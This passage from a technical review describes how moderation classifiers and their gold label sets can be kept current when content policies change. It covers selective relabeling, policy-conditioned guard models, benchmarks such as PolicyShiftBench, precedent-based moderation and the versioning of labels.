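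| Select by provenance, then retrain fully | 92.1% | 14.7% | 94.6% | 515 s |
| Select by provenance, then repair | 92.3% | 14.7% | 94.6% | 179 s |
| Select where the model is uncertain | 90.1% | 14.7% | 79.0% | 226 s |
| Select at random | 88.8% | 14.7% | 71.1% | 210 s |

The method comes within half a point of complete relabeling in less than a fifth of the time. It saves 814 seconds: 478 from selecting fewer records and 336 from repairing the model instead of rebuilding it.

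Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. A random 14.7% of the records should contain about 14.7% of the affected ones, not 71.1%, and the proof implies that selection by provenance should find all of them, not 94.6%. Either the fourth column isn't a simple share of affected records found, or it contains errors. The times for the four datasets also average 894 and 120 seconds, not the stated 993 and 179. The speed-up is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

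Relabeling every record took less than 17 minutes and gave the best accuracy, so many teams with data like this could simply do that. Lamaakal's method becomes more useful when the rule is slow to run, for example because it queries an outside service. It helps little when a revision affects most records. The method also keeps old rules and models, which could help when a temporary rule ends. When a definition returned after two others, the stored version reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% the first time.

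### Why prose is harder

A program can't apply the rule "insults between friends are allowed" to a stored post if no field records who is friends with whom. The conditions in a prose guideline are also hard to separate, since a new example under one clause may change how annotators read another. An ordinary label doesn't record which conditions the annotator thought were true.

Recording the clauses behind each label partly solves the last problem. If an annotator filed a post under both threats and insults, exempting some insults leaves it a violation because the clause on threats still applies. But annotators in Ruggeri's study often chose different clauses, so such a record is only evidence that the label is still correct.

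Selective relabeling would save the most in these cases. At the pace of the annotators who chose classes directly, relabeling 50,000 texts would take 500 hours, while relabeling 14.7% of them would take about 74. Lamaakal tested revisions that a program could not fully resolve. With 32 human labels, choosing uncertain records from the unresolved region gave an average F1 across classes of 89.2, compared with 83.5 for records chosen at random. But the definitions in RuleShift-Bench consist of conditions on recorded data, so those revisions are probably easier to settle than whether a joke is harassment.

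When a guideline is written in prose, a team can have a language model label the archive under both versions and ask people to review only the items whose labels differ. This misses any item whose label should change but that the model labels the same way both times. It also flags some items unnecessarily, because models change some labels when only the wording changes, as Mamaev and colleagues found with their paraphrases.

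### Training on contradictory policies

A policy-conditioned classifier takes the current policy as part of its input, so an editor can change the definition without retraining the model. But the model may ignore the policy text and apply a general concept of hate speech, as some language models did when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in a codebook. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training a small model on the same content under contradictory policies.

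Suppose a post calls an ethnic group lazy. A strict hate-speech policy prohibits it, while a narrow one prohibits only calls for violence. The training data contain the post twice, once with each policy and the resulting label. A model that ignores the policy can do no better than output 0.5 for both copies, which gives an average log loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero.

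The training labels have to follow from the policy text, or the model might do better by guessing what most people find offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore refined each policy with a procedure they call binocular labeling.

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. An automatic labeling tool based on GPT-4 labeled the same texts under both wordings.
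3. People reviewed only the texts with different labels, corrected those labels, and clarified the policy.
4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

The policies cover seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. Each subject has five policies, ranging from very permissive to very strict. Some subjects also have versions with small edits, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which bring their total to between 15 and 25 policies each.

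On texts and policy variants kept out of its training, CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.91 on hate speech, 0.90 on toxicity and 0.73 on harassment. GPT-4o, a much larger general model that is now fairly old, scored 0.87, 0.75 and 0.30. These tests favor CoPE because its training and test labels came from the same procedure and the new policies were variants of ones it had seen. On Ethos, an outside collection of hate speech, the two models tied at 0.84.

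The method needs policies that different readers apply in nearly the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues set the standard for agreement between people at an F1 of at least 0.9. Binocular labeling instead measures how consistently one tool responds to two wordings, and that consistency is easier to achieve. Chakrabarti and colleagues also avoided policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. An exemption for insults between friends would often need such information. They could not tell whether the low score on harassment came from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject.

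*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, applies a similar idea to conversations that include images. The developers widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions, and relabeled the same content under the edited rules. When the rules changed between test cases, the resulting model was 74.15% accurate, compared with 64.65% for a general model of similar size.

### Testing whether the verdict changes

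An ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model uses the policy it is given. If half the cases are violations, a model that always blocks has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 67%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, to detect models that ignore the policy. Its 2,000 cases use only 265 images, and almost every image is allowed under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy might allow a nude body in a textbook, while a family policy prohibits all nudity.

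The benchmark's Policy Shift Score groups cases that share an image and a type of risk. Within each group, it pairs every case that should be blocked with every case that should pass, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right. The score is the share of correct pairs in each group, averaged over all groups. Suppose three policies prohibit an image and four allow it, which makes 12 pairs. A model that is right on two of the three and three of the four gets 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, or 50%. A model that always blocks scores 0 because it is wrong on every case that should pass.

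| Model | Average F1 | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B (specialized guardrail) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B (specialized guardrail) | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B (specialized guardrail) | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The six specialized guardrails, models built to detect unsafe content, scored between 1.6 and 10.5. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right in 25% of pairs. The guardrails did worse because they usually gave the same verdict under both policies.

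Song and colleagues trained their model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows the same image. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, they penalized the model whenever its score for "block" under the blocking policy did not exceed its score under the allowing policy by at least a fixed margin. Without this extra penalty, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

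Half of the test cases use policies from the same family as the training policies, and the other half use policies the model had not seen. The second half is more relevant to a revised guideline. On that half, PolicyShiftGuard kept its lead on the Policy Shift Score, with 70.4 to Gemini's 55.9, but Gemini was more accurate overall, at 78.3% to 69.9%. PolicyShiftGuard takes about 0.16 seconds per image and Gemini about 6, which matters for a filter that has to check every upload.

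In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that prohibits kissing. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, pairs each harmful image with a near-copy from which an editing program has removed the harmful detail. They fine-tuned one model only on labels from the most permissive policy. Because those labels were all "safe", the model unsurprisingly classified every image as safe under all five policies.

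Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 on that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered accuracy on the most permissive policy from 47% to 41%. Scores on the other three changed by less than 4 points. Training on one policy therefore mostly didn't help with the others, but it didn't severely harm performance on them either. Piao and colleagues' alternative was reinforcement learning with policies in the prompt, which lowered the model's average score across the five policies from 48.7 to 45.6. Adding edited images to the training data raised the average to 49.4.

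### Precedents and corrections

Lu and colleagues store the policy as labeled examples. Their system, CaseLaw, summarizes each post, keeps the phrases that might make it risky, and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its current label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models.

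In the simulated revision that reduced the precision of a fine-tuned model by 12 points, CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. But the revision changed a fifth of all labels, so moderators would have to correct about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases. The comparison apparently doesn't include a model retrained on the same corrections, so it is stronger evidence that fresh labels help than that precedents beat retraining. The library can also contain both old and new labels, like a mixed archive, and if most of the cases nearest to a post still have old labels, they will outvote the corrected ones.

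Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged but reverses some of its verdicts. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train two small linear models on the classifier's internal activity. One estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to conflict with the deployer's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses a verdict if it is more likely to conflict with the policy than to agree with it.

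In tests with three classifiers on two datasets, the corrections raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations, by 1 to 13 percentage points. They caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, though in three combinations they also blocked more harmless items.

In a test that resembles a real revision, Sandoval and Topcu added a clause under which a chatbot violates the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had not learned this rule. On one dataset, their detection rate was about 12 points lower for violations of the new clause than for violations of the familiar ones. The correction reduced this gap to at most 1.8 points, but a larger gap remained on the other dataset.

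The method needs labeled examples of the new policy and access to the classifier's internal activity, which commercial services rarely provide. It works only if the classifier already represents the relevant feature. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, produced the labels, so the corrections move verdicts toward how that model applies the policy. Sandoval and Topcu use the same estimates to detect changes in traffic, but their monitor, like others that work without new labels, would miss a revised policy.

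### Computed labels and human judgment

PolicyShiftBench could cover many policies because its images were labeled for features, such as a visible weapon or a medical setting, rather than for violations. Three vision-language models labeled each feature, and the majority answer was kept. A program then applied each policy to the recorded features. A new policy that uses the same features needs a new rule but no new annotation, so relabeling takes almost no work.

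In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, the features people reported implied more violations than other people found when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. Labels computed from features may therefore follow the text of a policy and still differ from what the people who wrote the policy would decide when looking at the same image.

When Song and colleagues had people judge cases without seeing the computed labels, 88% of the answers matched the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. The benchmark counts the mismatches as human errors, but in some of them the computed label may be the questionable one. The mismatches need not go in the direction that Balagopalan and colleagues found. In the first half, human accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 89.1% imply that 49% of all cases were violations that people correctly blocked. If half of the cases were violations,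 nearly all the mismatches were images that people blocked but the rules allowed.

Ruggeri's method may also shift labels, since its annotators don't know which class a criterion leads to. An annotator might readily agree that a post "mocks a person's appearance" but hesitate if they knew their answer would label it harassment. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the classes with good reason, since annotators who see them might choose a class first and then look for a clause to justify it.

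Whether a team can safely compute new labels from recorded features depends on the policy. If a rule prohibits any image with a legible license plate, computing the label from a recorded feature is probably fine. If it prohibits "sexually suggestive" images, the team could use the recorded features to find images that the revision might affect, and then have people judge them under the new policy. It could also have people judge a random sample under both versions, as in the dual coding of death certificates. The team could then check the computed labels against these judgments before training a model on them.

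### Why the gold set still needs a version and a date

When a classifier takes its written policy as input, editing the policy changes the classifier's definition at once, but the labels in the gold set stay the same. A classifier that followed the new policy perfectly would lose points on the old gold set, while one that kept applying the old policy would keep its score. Editing a policy is much easier than retraining a model, so revisions may become more frequent, and each one can make some gold labels outdated.

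Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a test must score each decision against the text and the policy together. Every gold label should therefore be stored with the version of the guideline it follows. After a revision, the team should add new labels for the affected posts and keep the old ones under the old version number. Posts labeled differently under the two versions can then serve as pairs, like those in PolicyShiftBench, to test whether the classifier changes its verdict.

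A random sample may contain very few posts affected by a guideline revision, so these posts also need a separate sample. A team could test the classifier on 200 affected posts and 200 others. Suppose the revision affects 4% of all posts, and the classifier is right on 60% of these and 97% of the others. Its overall accuracy is then 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 97% = 95.5%, which looks good even though the classifier gets 40% of the affected posts wrong.

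A version number identifies the text that annotators were supposed to follow, but not how they applied it. Labels made under the same version can still conflict, for example because annotators' judgments drifted or a supervisor gave an instruction in a meeting. If each label also has a date, the team can compare labels from before and after the meeting. Without dates, the team can see that the labels conflict but not when the change began.
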